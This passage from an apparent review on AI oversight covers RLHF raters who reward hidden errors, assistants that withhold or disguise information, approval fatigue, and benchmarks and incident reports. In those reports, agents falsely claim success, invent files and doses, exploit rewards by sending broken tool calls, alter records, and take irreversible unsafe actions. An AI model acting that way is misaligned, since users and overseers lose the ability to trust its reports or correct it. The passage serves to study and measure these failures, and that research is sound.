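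| | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Failure shown in the log | −4 | −4 |
| Failure hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Average if the agent shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average if the agent hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on these ratings favours the agent that hides errors, by 4.5 to 3.5, although the rater would be better off with the other agent.

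A more suspicious rater could reverse this. If the rater thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability p, the log's expected score is 1 − 6p. Logging the failure honestly scores −4, which is higher only if p is above 5/6 (about 83%). In general, if the rater deducts r extra points for hiding a failure, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), which falls as the deduction grows.

But suspicion can also do harm. If CUDA installs correctly only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver and collect 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure would value that at −4.4. The agent then gets its best rating by attempting the installation openly, which shows that it isn't hiding anything but fails nine times out of ten and averages −2.5. In this example, no level of suspicion leads training to the right behaviour when CUDA's chance of success is above zero but below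 one in three.

### Deceptive inflation, overjustification and the theorem

Lang and colleagues turn these two failures into definitions. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. The return of a run, written G, is its true total value to the rater. The return as it looks to the rater, G_obs, is the average value of all the runs that could have produced what the rater saw, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Two errors follow from the difference:

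- overestimation error = G_obs − G, or zero if that is negative
- underestimation error = G − G_obs, or zero if that is negative

The hidden CUDA failure has an overestimation error of −2 − (−5) = 3. Since it happens in half of all runs, the policy of hiding errors has an average overestimation error of 1.5.

A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. Discarding the error messages meets both conditions. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but is truly worth less, as when the agent attempts a hopeless installation to dispel the rater's suspicion. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole weekly hour with their advisor on it, leaving no time to discuss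 what to do next.

The theorem covers cases where the policy a rater ranks highest is worse than the truly best policy, which the rater ranks lower. Compared with the truly best policy, the rater's favourite must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any run,

G_obs = G + overestimation error − underestimation error,

and the same holds for averages over many runs. Switching from the truly best policy to the rater's favourite lowers the true value and raises the apparent value. That is possible only if overestimation goes up, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation goes down, which is overjustification. In the CUDA example, the true value falls by 0.5 and the overestimation error rises by 1.5, so the apparent value rises by 1.

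The theorem therefore mostly classifies what goes wrong once the rater's favourite policy differs from the best one, without showing how often they differ or by how much. The examples are stronger evidence that the danger is real, because they require only a silent log and a moderately trusting rater.

Several assumptions stand behind the result:

- The same events always produce the same log.
- The training procedure has unlimited comparisons to learn from and treats them as if the raters had seen everything.
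- Raters make random mistakes, but choose the better-looking run more often the bigger the gap.
- Raters don't know the agent's policy. An ideal reasoner who knew it exactly would value it correctly on average, even without looking at a log.
- What raters see depends on what happened, and not on what the agent tells them about it.

Real raters are unlikely to be this consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The last assumption is the furthest from how people use coding agents, since many users read little except the agent's own final report. Lang and colleagues mention that an AI system could manage someone's money and falsely assure them that it is growing, but they leave such cases out of the mathematics. Including them would probably make hiding information easier, because the agent would write the log itself.

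They also trained small simulated agents on the choices of a simulated rater. In the CUDA example, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts. No people took part, so the experiment checks the algebra but not whether human raters think this way. Later work applies the idea to evaluating agents. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from the observation that evaluators must rely on partial evidence because inspecting everything an agent does takes too many resources.

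### Logs that show too much

The same model can also produce an agent that clutters the log. In the example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. The agent can instead choose detailed logging, which confirms a success but fills the log with text the rater would rather not see.

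Compared with stopping after installing Python, a quiet success is worth 5 points, a success with a cluttered log 4, and a failure −1. If NumPy installs correctly half the time, quiet installation is the best choice, averaging 2 points against 1.5 for installation with a cluttered log and 0 for stopping.

But an agent that succeeds quietly produces the same log as one that never tried. A distrustful rater, who puts the chance of a quiet success at only 10%, values the silent log at 0.5 points. Detailed logging then gets the best rating, and the person gets clutter they didn't want. A trusting rater, who puts the chance at 90%, values the same log at 4.5 points. The agent then does best by not installing NumPy at all, since it gets most of the credit without risking a visible error. Skipping the installation counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification.

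Training leads to clutter when the rater's trust is below 30% and to skipped work when it is above. Quiet installation, the behaviour the rater wants, never gets the best rating, because an agent that stops produces the same silent log with no risk of failing. A developer who responded to skipped work by telling raters to be more sceptical could end up with longer logs instead.

In the model, clutter is only unpleasant, and the rater still reads and understands all of it. In a real log of thousands of lines, the rater could also miss the one line that matters. An agent that had learned to document everything would then overwhelm its overseer without withholding anything.

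### Observation interference

The agent that discards error messages does so because its score depends on the rater's impression. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether an assistant would ever withhold information without that incentive. In their model, a person and an AI assistant share a reward, so the assistant gains nothing by looking good. Each may see things the other can't, and only the person knows what they want.

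An action by the assistant counts as observation interference if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing anything else about the situation, but couldn't produce the first from the second. For example, a list of three file names is more informative than the line "Read 3 files", because anyone could write that line from the list but couldn't recover the names from it.

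The definition requires the other action to have the same effect on the world because assistants often face a trade-off between informing people and getting the job done. Suppose the online shop's agent could delete the test orders with one fast command that prints only a total, or one at a time, which would print every order number but slow the shop's website for an hour. The owner learns less from the fast command but may well prefer it. Now suppose the fast command also prints the order numbers and the agent discards them. The deletion is the same whether or not the agent discards the numbers, so the only difference is in what the owner knows. The definition counts only this second case as interference.

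This condition also limits what the definition covers. An agent that acts too fast for anyone to follow doesn't count as interfering, since acting more slowly would have a different effect on the world. Two actions also rarely have exactly the same effect, so on a strict reading an agent could excuse many omissions by saying that each saved a second. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge a smaller flaw, which is that the definition ignores what the person already knows. It can therefore count an assistant as interfering if it hides the computer's Linux version from someone who has just read it.

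They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still judge correctly how likely each possibility is. Interference leaves that person less certain, but not misled. Most users of AI agents don't know the agent's policy, so for them interference is closer to deception.

### Logging when both sides want the same thing

One of their examples again involves installing CUDA, but this time the assistant shows errors. It is working on a remote machine where logging is off, and it can either install CUDA without a log or switch logging on first. The installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Not running it scores 0.

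Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so the person does better not to run it and gets 0. With a log, they run the experiment only after a success, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An assistant that shares the person's reward therefore switches logging on.

The two CUDA examples differ mainly in what determines the agent's reward. In the RLHF example, it is how a finished run looks. In the logging example, it is what the person can do with the information afterwards, so an error message becomes useful to both the agent and the person.

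Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant sees nothing that the person can't work out from their own observations, the two always have an optimal joint strategy in which the assistant never interferes. Coding agents don't meet that condition, because they read files and command output that their users never see.

### Three reasons to withhold information from someone you want to help

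**An assistant may hide options to pass on what it knows.** A person asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of CUDA, of which there are at most ten. Some won't work with the other software on the machine, and only the assistant can see which. It can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove every incompatible version, so that whichever one the person picks will work. If two of six versions were compatible and the assistant left the list alone, someone choosing at random would pick a working version only a third of the time.

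This seems to contradict a standard result in decision theory, that a person who chooses well is never worse off for having more information. Emmons and colleagues resolve the apparent contradiction by judging interference by the assistant's whole policy instead of by single actions. A person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which the full list didn't show. They prove that, by this standard, a best solution without interference always exists.

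A person who doesn't know the list has been filtered can still pick a version that works. But they might conclude that the other versions don't exist, and never think of upgrading the software that makes those versions incompatible. They would then understand the situation less well, which could matter when they next have to step in.

**To learn what the person wants.** A person is choosing between two computers for a job, and both have ordinary processors and no graphics chips. The person cares a little about the brand of processor and a lot about graphics chips, but the assistant doesn't know whether they want graphics chips or want to avoid them. Later, the assistant will have to choose a machine for them. If it disguises one of the two computers as a machine with graphics chips, the person's choice reveals that preference. In the example's numbers, the disguise risks at most 1 point now,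 while the later choice is worth 10 points if the assistant knows the preference and an average of 5 if it has to guess between two equally likely ones.

By ordinary standards, this is a lie, because the assistant shows a machine that doesn't exist rather than just leaving something out. This example is also the least convincing one, since an assistant could ask instead. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking every time would be tiresome if the assistant had many decisions to make. That is true, but one question about graphics chips would cover many later jobs.

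**An assistant may hide information to make a hard choice easier.** A person must choose between two options for a command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better option. After reading the summary, the person expects the better option to be worth 4.

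Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. The chance of picking the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 people choose at random, and at high values they almost never make a mistake. At β = 1:

| What the person reads | Gap in value | Chance of picking the better option | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
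| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |

The manual averages (6.99 + 0.73)/2 = 3.86, so the summary does better, at 3.93. With the manual, people sometimes learn that the difference is small and then choose badly.

The advantage is under 2%, and it reverses for people who choose more carelessly. At β = 0.1, the manual gives the better result, 2.60 to 2.39, because knowing that 7 points are at stake does more to guide a careless person to the right option. Emmons and colleagues prove that for low enough values of β, extra information never makes people worse off in a single decision of this kind.

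This example supports short summaries less than it appears to. The paper describes the manual as long and easy to misread, but length plays no part in the calculation. The mistakes come entirely from the assumption that people who learn that one option is slightly better will still pick the other one 27% of the time. Someone who had just read which option was better would probably make fewer mistakes. The example proves that a helpful assistant can have a reason to withhold information from a person who makes mistakes, but it doesn't measure how much harm information overload does.

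### An assistant that doubts its user

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products, each worth the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees one number for every product. The assistant sees the other number for some of them, and can hide products before the person chooses.

The extreme cases are easy to work out from the game's rules. Suppose the assistant sees its number for two of the five products. The table shows the average value of the person's choice if the assistant hides the products that look worst to it.

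| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person always picks the highest number they see |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| One | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Four | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the person chooses at random, the assistant should hide all but one product, in effect making the choice itself, even though it knows less about the products than the person does. If the person is attentive, hiding one product helps slightly, but hiding four wastes most of what the person knows. In the simulations, hiding anything makes the outcome worse when the assistant has no information of its own.

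This result is a concern for oversight because an assistant that shared its user's goals and had watched them approve nearly all its requests might conclude that they choose almost at random, and stop offering them real choices. Doing so could even be right for the task at hand. But the game ends after one choice, so it leaves out any loss of skill or awareness in people who no longer choose. It also leaves out the possibility that the assistant is wrong about what they want.

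### What communication removes

Communication removes some of these incentives. If the assistant can freely tell the person everything it sees, there is always a best solution in which it doesn't interfere at the level of single actions. In the CUDA list, it would leave all the versions in place and say which ones work. Removing the need for the disguised computer also requires that the person can tell the assistant what they want, because in that example the assistant lacks information.

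In the example of the manual and the summary, the problem is how the person chooses. Communication wouldn't fix it, because each side can find out anything the other knows.

A coding agent can send messages and receive answers, so in principle it has little need to shorten a list silently or disguise a choice. Emmons and colleagues warn that the proofs don't account for the time people spend reading messages or the chance that they misunderstand them. They suggest that future systems could show when they are interfering and let users override the interference. In the CUDA example, the agent could tell the user that it has hidden four incompatible versions and offer a way to bring them back. The user would still have the benefit of a short list but would know that it was incomplete.

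The proofs also describe assistants that have found the best possible policy, and finding it is computationally intractable for all but small problems. The proofs show which incentives exist, but real agents may respond to those incentives only roughly or not at all.

### Tired users and approvals that train the agent

Both models take the person's judgement as fixed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents and overseers could make each other worse over time. In the feedback loop they propose, tired users approve more, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training on them produces agents whose work is easier to approve. Confident summaries and simplified plans then give users even less reason to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval doesn't reliably mean that the work was well checked. Mitchell and colleagues warn that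 the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward system.

In the CUDA example, a rater's fatigue could change which policy training favors. Suppose hiding a failure loses 5 extra points, so that training favors honest logging only if the rater suspects a hidden failure in more than 50% of silent logs. An alert rater who suspects one in 60% of them would value hiding errors at 3.0, below the 3.5 for showing them. If the same rater is tired and suspects one in only 30%, the value of hiding rises to 4.5 and training switches to it. The true value of hiding is 1.0 in both cases. The levels of suspicion are invented, but they show that training can reverse its result with no change in the task or the agent's abilities.

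The evidence is stronger for some steps of the loop than for others. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session. This supports the claim that tired users approve more, although fatigue may not be the only cause.

Cursor uses people's responses to its coding agent, Composer, as reward signals in training, and can release a newly trained version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains that the company's model for suggesting code also learns from which suggestions people accept and reject. Neither case shows a company training on answers to permission prompts, where approval fatigue is best documented. But careless acceptance could affect these signals too. For example,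 Cursor reported that the agent's edits stayed in the code more often, and an edit can stay because nobody has looked at it.

The next step, from training on such signals to agents that are easier to approve, has only partial support. Composer did learn to exploit its rewards, in two ways:

- Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the agent sent an invalid instruction to one of its tools. Composer began sending broken instructions on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures didn't count against it.
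- Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Left alone, this would have sharply reduced how often it edited anything.

The broken instructions closely resemble the discarded error messages in Lang and colleagues' example, since in both cases a failure disappears before anyone can score it. However, Composer exploited the way Cursor calculated rewards rather than the inattention of tired users. Asking more questions also involves the user more, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the loop. Experiments on models trained with human raters test this step more directly.

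Cursor's team argues that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to finish a job are less forgiving than an automatic test and each attempt to game the reward becomes a bug report. If the reward captures what users want, a higher score means a better model. That argument works for failures that users or the company can see. Cursor noticed the excess of questions through its monitoring, and a falling number of edits is easy to spot on a chart. But an agent that had learned to leave failed attempts out of its reports would draw fewer complaints and score higher.

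The team also expects feedback to become clearer as agents work for hours at a time, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. But this feedback could still be wrong, since the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects in finished code.

The last step, in which agents that are easy to approve wear down their overseers further, is conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted agreeable chatbots, but those people weren't supervising agents. They call the loop "potential" and propose looking for it by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. A link wouldn't prove that training caused it, since users may also tire faster when an agent's reports all sound equally sure.

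## Tests of how models report their own work

An agent's report can leave something out or state something false. The shop's agent might not mention that it loosened the filter, or might claim to have checked every order when it hadn't. An agent can also change or delete the records that would let a person check, as the shop's agent would if it erased the log. None of these alone would show that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

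### Raters before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether training on human ratings makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

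People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each reading question. They could see the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), too long to read in that time. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

The reward during training came from automatic stand-ins for human raters. On the reading task, one stand-in was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on their general preferences between chatbots. On the programming task, the model received the reward if its program passed the two easiest tests.

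| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly any better at the tasks, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, people did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward, so they hadn't become careless.

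The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people thought to run. Inventing evidence is misreporting, but the experiment showed only how it affected raters, and Wen and colleagues call the behavior unintended. When they instead rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause.

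### What a later check found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward was more flawed than it had seemed. In the reading task, the stand-in raters never received the story. The model being trained received only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could mainly learn to sound correct.

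They repeated the training for one of the two reading set-ups, this time giving a newer model the full story and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They conclude that the missing text fully explains why the original model gained reward without becoming more accurate. But when they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little and still showed no sign of gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. The newer model or the added reasoning therefore seems to have mattered too.

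Chandna and colleagues found that the training had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human judgements. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' raters really were fooled, and the result fits the theorem on raters with partial views. But it is poor evidence of how often this happens when a company trains a model properly, and the figures in the table probably overstate that rate.

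### Agents that could not do the task

Wen and colleagues' models took no actions, so they had no failed step to hide. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as asked, for instance because a tool was broken. They looked for "agentic upward deception", which they named after employees who hide bad news from their superiors. They define it as a final report that makes the task look successful when the record of the agent's actions shows that the task failed.

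The users gave ordinary instructions and never encouraged the agent to lie. GPT-5, one of the models tested, judged whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

| Obstacle | What counted as deception | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answering without disclosing it | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answering without disclosing it | 76% | 55–90% |
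| The file is unreadable, but a similar one lies beside it | Using the other file without disclosing it | 54% | 3–90% |
| There is no download tool | Not mentioning the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
| There is no download tool | Inventing the file and passing it off as real | 22% | 5–43% |
| The document to download doesn't exist | Not mentioning that it is missing | about 60% | 0–83% |
| The document to download doesn't exist | Inventing the file and passing it off as real | about 45% | 0–70% |

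Most rows measure whether an agent stays silent about a failure, though an agent that answers confidently after failing to read a file also implies that it has read it. Inventing a file is worse, because a user who doubts the report and checks the folder will find false evidence there, in a document with the right name. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but when the document didn't exist, it always labelled them as synthetic, which counted as honest.

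In some runs the agent had the information it failed to pass on. One agent looked for the dose of a blood thinner, and its own program printed "Dose found: None". The agent then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Ignorance can't explain this, but the run doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive the user. Guo and colleagues suggest two more ordinary causes: training rewards answers that look complete, and a tool's failure appears as one line of text that the agent may treat as a minor glitch.

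Guo and colleagues also told three of the models not to guess and to report anything that went wrong. The rate of deception on the reading tasks fell from 64% to 25% for one model, 78% to 30% for another and 83% to 50% for the third. Their abstract describes such reductions as "limited", which understates a drop of 33 to 48 points from a few added sentences. But even with that instruction, a user would still have received a misleading answer at least a quarter of the time.

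Dropping the demand for a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list, helped nearly as much, with falls of 23 to 40 points. Part of the problem is therefore how people ask, since an agent that may only answer A, B, C or D cannot say "I couldn't open the file". Invented files were harder to prevent. When the researchers removed the follow-up task and asked only for the download, the agents admitted failure somewhat more often but invented files at least as often as before.

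### Giving the agent somewhere to report failure

A newer benchmark supports the idea that the format matters. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models a user's request and the output of a tool that had already failed. The models only had to write the reply. Human annotators marked a reply as a "false success" if it claimed without evidence that something had worked, for example that tests had passed when the test program had crashed.

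Each model answered all 100 requests under three conditions: with no special instruction, with an instruction to be open about limitations, and with a form to fill in. The form had fields for the task's status, the evidence, the limitation and the next action.

| Model | No special instruction | Told to be open | Form with four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
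| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |

Among the three models tested first (Claude, GPT and Nemotron), nearly all the false claims of success came from two kinds of request. A fifth of the requests forced the model to choose between given answers, and on these the models falsely claimed success 85% of the time. Another fifth pressed the model to conceal the failure. The rate on these can't have been above 57.5%, since the three models averaged 28.5% overall. On the remaining three-fifths, which included requests with no pressure and requests that stressed urgency, the rate was near zero.

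These models misreported their work mostly when the request pushed them to. They could see the failure, so ignorance does not explain the misreports, but a model that picks an option because the user insisted on one is not obviously pursuing its own aim.

The near-zero rate without pressure looks much better than Guo and colleagues' results. Newer models may be more honest, but the test was also easier because the model had just seen the failure, whereas an agent in a real session may have seen it twenty steps earlier.

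The form is easy to use and appears to work very well. The share of useful replies rose from 75% to 99% with it. However, Zhu and colleagues included no working tools, so the form might also make a model report failure when it has succeeded. They also changed the wording and layout together, so it is unclear which helped.

### Problems the agent never noticed

An agent can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined the records of long agent runs. In software engineering, the agents' reasoning overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases. They still solved 72% of the tasks, because a failing test or an error message often revealed what they had missed.

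Nothing comparable caught the agents' unsafe actions. A safety audit of the runs found 65 such actions, none necessary for the task. The agents took 97% of them without acknowledging any risk, and 75% were irreversible. Many came late in a long run, when an agent short of space deleted files to keep going. The run then ended without an error, so nothing in the record drew attention to the loss.

The most innocent omissions may be the hardest to fix by asking for honesty. An agent that regards deleting some files as tidying up can fill in the "limitation" field truthfully, as far as it can tell, and leave the deletion out. To find out about side effects like these, a user would need a list of deleted files that comes from the computer rather than the agent.

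### What Anthropic reports about its own models

AI companies release new models with system cards, which are long documents on the models' abilities and risks. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test of how honestly a model summarises its code. Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates don't distinguish summaries that leave out a problem from summaries that deny it.

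The improvement is large, but it probably makes the remaining dishonest summaries harder to catch, as the steady routine did in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment. A person who finds that two in three summaries are dishonest will check them all, but may soon stop checking if only one in twenty is.

The same card reviews 886 real sessions of everyday work inside Anthropic. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the review, which found six recurring kinds of failure. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The summary calls this lying. Stating a guess as fact does mislead the reader, but the model could equally have misjudged how much it knew.

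According to the notes in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of outputs (two in a million) from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. This is much lower than the rates of several per cent found in tests, but the results are compatible because most outputs in ordinary work give a model nothing to hide, and monitoring counts only the dishonesty it can recognise. The figure is weak evidence of how often the model is honest after something has gone wrong, when the overseer most needs honesty.

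### Altered records and evidence of intent

Active removal is the rarest finding in this literature and has the least data behind it. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. In some, the model acted against the user's instructions for a reason of its own, such as protecting another model. These cases come closer to showing intent than anything in the benchmarks. Case studies are meant to give researchers something concrete to test for, and they can't show how common the behaviour is.

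Models that misbehave in real incidents don't always try to hide it. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed several cases in which Claude had taken offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It judged the actions misaligned, but found that Claude had never tried to conceal the evidence.

Researchers have also looked for intent in the model's internal activity. According to the notes in *Section 4a*, Anthropic found activity associated with concealment while Mythos Preview was breaking rules, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of it. This is the most direct evidence of intent so far, although the activity could also mean that the model recognised its action as something a person would call concealment. According to the same notes, important omissions and misleading claims about the model's own actions fell sharply.

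Detectors that look inside a model may also miss flawed work that its developers did not intend. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that almost perfectly spotted flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than chance on their own RLHF-trained model.

A month after the cybersecurity assessment, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, such as working around a fee to reach data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The report groups these cases into four categories by what Claude did, not by how Claude described it afterwards. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so readers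 cannot calculate a rate. Anthropic found most of the cases by going back through the transcripts in a review that began in July 2026, a check that a user who reads only the agent's final message does not make.

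## Ways to measure lost awareness

A transcript shows what an agent did, but not what its user knew at the time. Two shop owners could watch the same run and approve the same commands, even if only one realises the agent is working on the live database. To tell them apart, researchers have to question them, test them with planted faults or study how they work.

### Freezing the task to ask questions

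Mica Endsley devised the best-known test of situation awareness. The researcher stops the task at a moment the person can't predict, blanks the display, and asks the person what was happening and what would happen next. The researcher then checks the answers against the machine's records.

In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), people did several jobs at once in a simulation, including managing fuel pumps and tanks. After each trial they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness, drawn at random from a bank of 91. A perception question might be whether a certain pump was on. An understanding question might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which depends on every pump connected to the tank. Participants earned money for each correct answer.

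Someone who guessed every answer would average 9 out of 18 and score 12 or more about 12% of the time. The method is therefore better for comparing groups than for judging one person from one test.

Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, a study that Endsley co-authored, point out that the need to freeze a simulation limits the method in real settings. They tested two kinds of brain recording as alternatives. A coding agent is easier to study than an aircraft in flight, because it can usually wait while its user answers. A researcher could pause the shop's agent at a random moment, hide the screen and ask the owner:

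- Has any command failed since you set the task?
- Is the script connected to the live database or the copy?
- If you let the agent continue, which data could its next command change?

The agent's log and settings file contain the answers to the first two questions. The third is about what could change, because the same agent may take a different step on another run.

The questions can mislead because they teach people what to watch. An owner who has twice had to name the database will probably check it the third time. Drawing the questions from a large bank reduces this problem. The test also partly measures memory, because the screen is blank while people answer. An owner who always looks up the database before approving a deletion may oversee the agent well and still fail. For work that can wait, it might be fairer to leave the screen on and time how long people take to find the answer.

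Researchers also disagree about how much the scores matter. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) describe concerns that situation awareness may not capture the mental processes behind good performance, and used a meta-analysis to examine how closely situation awareness and performance are related. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. The test is therefore useful, but some people who know what is going on will still respond badly. To count as better, a display should have to improve what overseers do as well as their test answers.

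### Planted errors and needless refusals

Planted errors test whether people catch mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that an employer could offer a person who misses them a break, a different task or retraining.

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 55 programming students using a tool that suggested one line of code at a time. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as counting down where the program should count up, to check whether students noticed. Students who more often accepted suggestions with a single keypress tended to fail more of these checks (a correlation of 0.73). This is partly built into the measure, because a student who accepts every suggestion will fail every check, while one who ignores them all will pass without reading any.

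A catch rate should therefore be reported with a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items the person rejects. Suppose Ana and Ben each review 200 requests from an agent, of which 20 are dangerous.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 9 of 180 (5%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| Share of refusals that were justified | 64% | 18% |
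| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The last row comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. The theory assumes that each request gives the overseer some impression of danger, and that the overseer refuses when the impression passes a personal threshold. Impressions vary along a bell curve for harmless requests and along another, further up the scale, for dangerous ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations:

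d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For Ana this gives 0.842 − (−1.645) = 2.49, and for Ben 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.09.

Ben catches as many dangerous requests as Ana only because he refuses so much. If he cut his needless refusals to Ana's 5% to avoid holding up the work, and his d′ stayed the same, he would catch only 29% of the dangerous requests.

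Calculated with this formula, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 between the first and last versions of Hossain and colleagues' permission prompt. Nobody can calculate sensitivity for Anthropic's 1,053 testers without their false-alarm rate.

Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study learned after the first round that one of their three solutions had failed, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Hutchison and colleagues didn't warn their students about the wrong suggestions, and an ethics board approved this. An employer who plants errors without warning staff risks losing their trust, but announcing the practice may make staff seem more vigilant than they usually are.

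When planted errors are rare enough to be realistic, it takes a long time to measure how well a user catches them. A user who meets ten in a year and catches five could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Retraining someone after one miss would mostly be a reaction to chance. The catch rate for a whole team is much more informative.

### Time to stop and time to take over

An overseer who notices a fault may still act too late. "Time to stop" is the time from the first visible sign of trouble until the agent can do no more harm. "Time to take over" starts at the same point but lasts until the person understands the situation and is doing the work correctly. The shop's owner can stop the agent by pressing one key, but taking over requires working out which real orders have disappeared and restoring them.

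A researcher can measure lost awareness by planting a fault at a known time, recording how long the person takes to act, and comparing that delay with the time available to intervene. Timing should start when a sign of the fault appears. Starting at an alert leaves out the time people need to notice a problem unaided, which is often the longest part of the delay. The operator in Tempe took control three seconds after an alert earlier in her journey, but that doesn't show how quickly she would have noticed a pedestrian without one.

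Timing should also continue after the person presses stop, because stopping an agent may not cancel a request it has already sent. In the PocketOS case, a single request deleted the database. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

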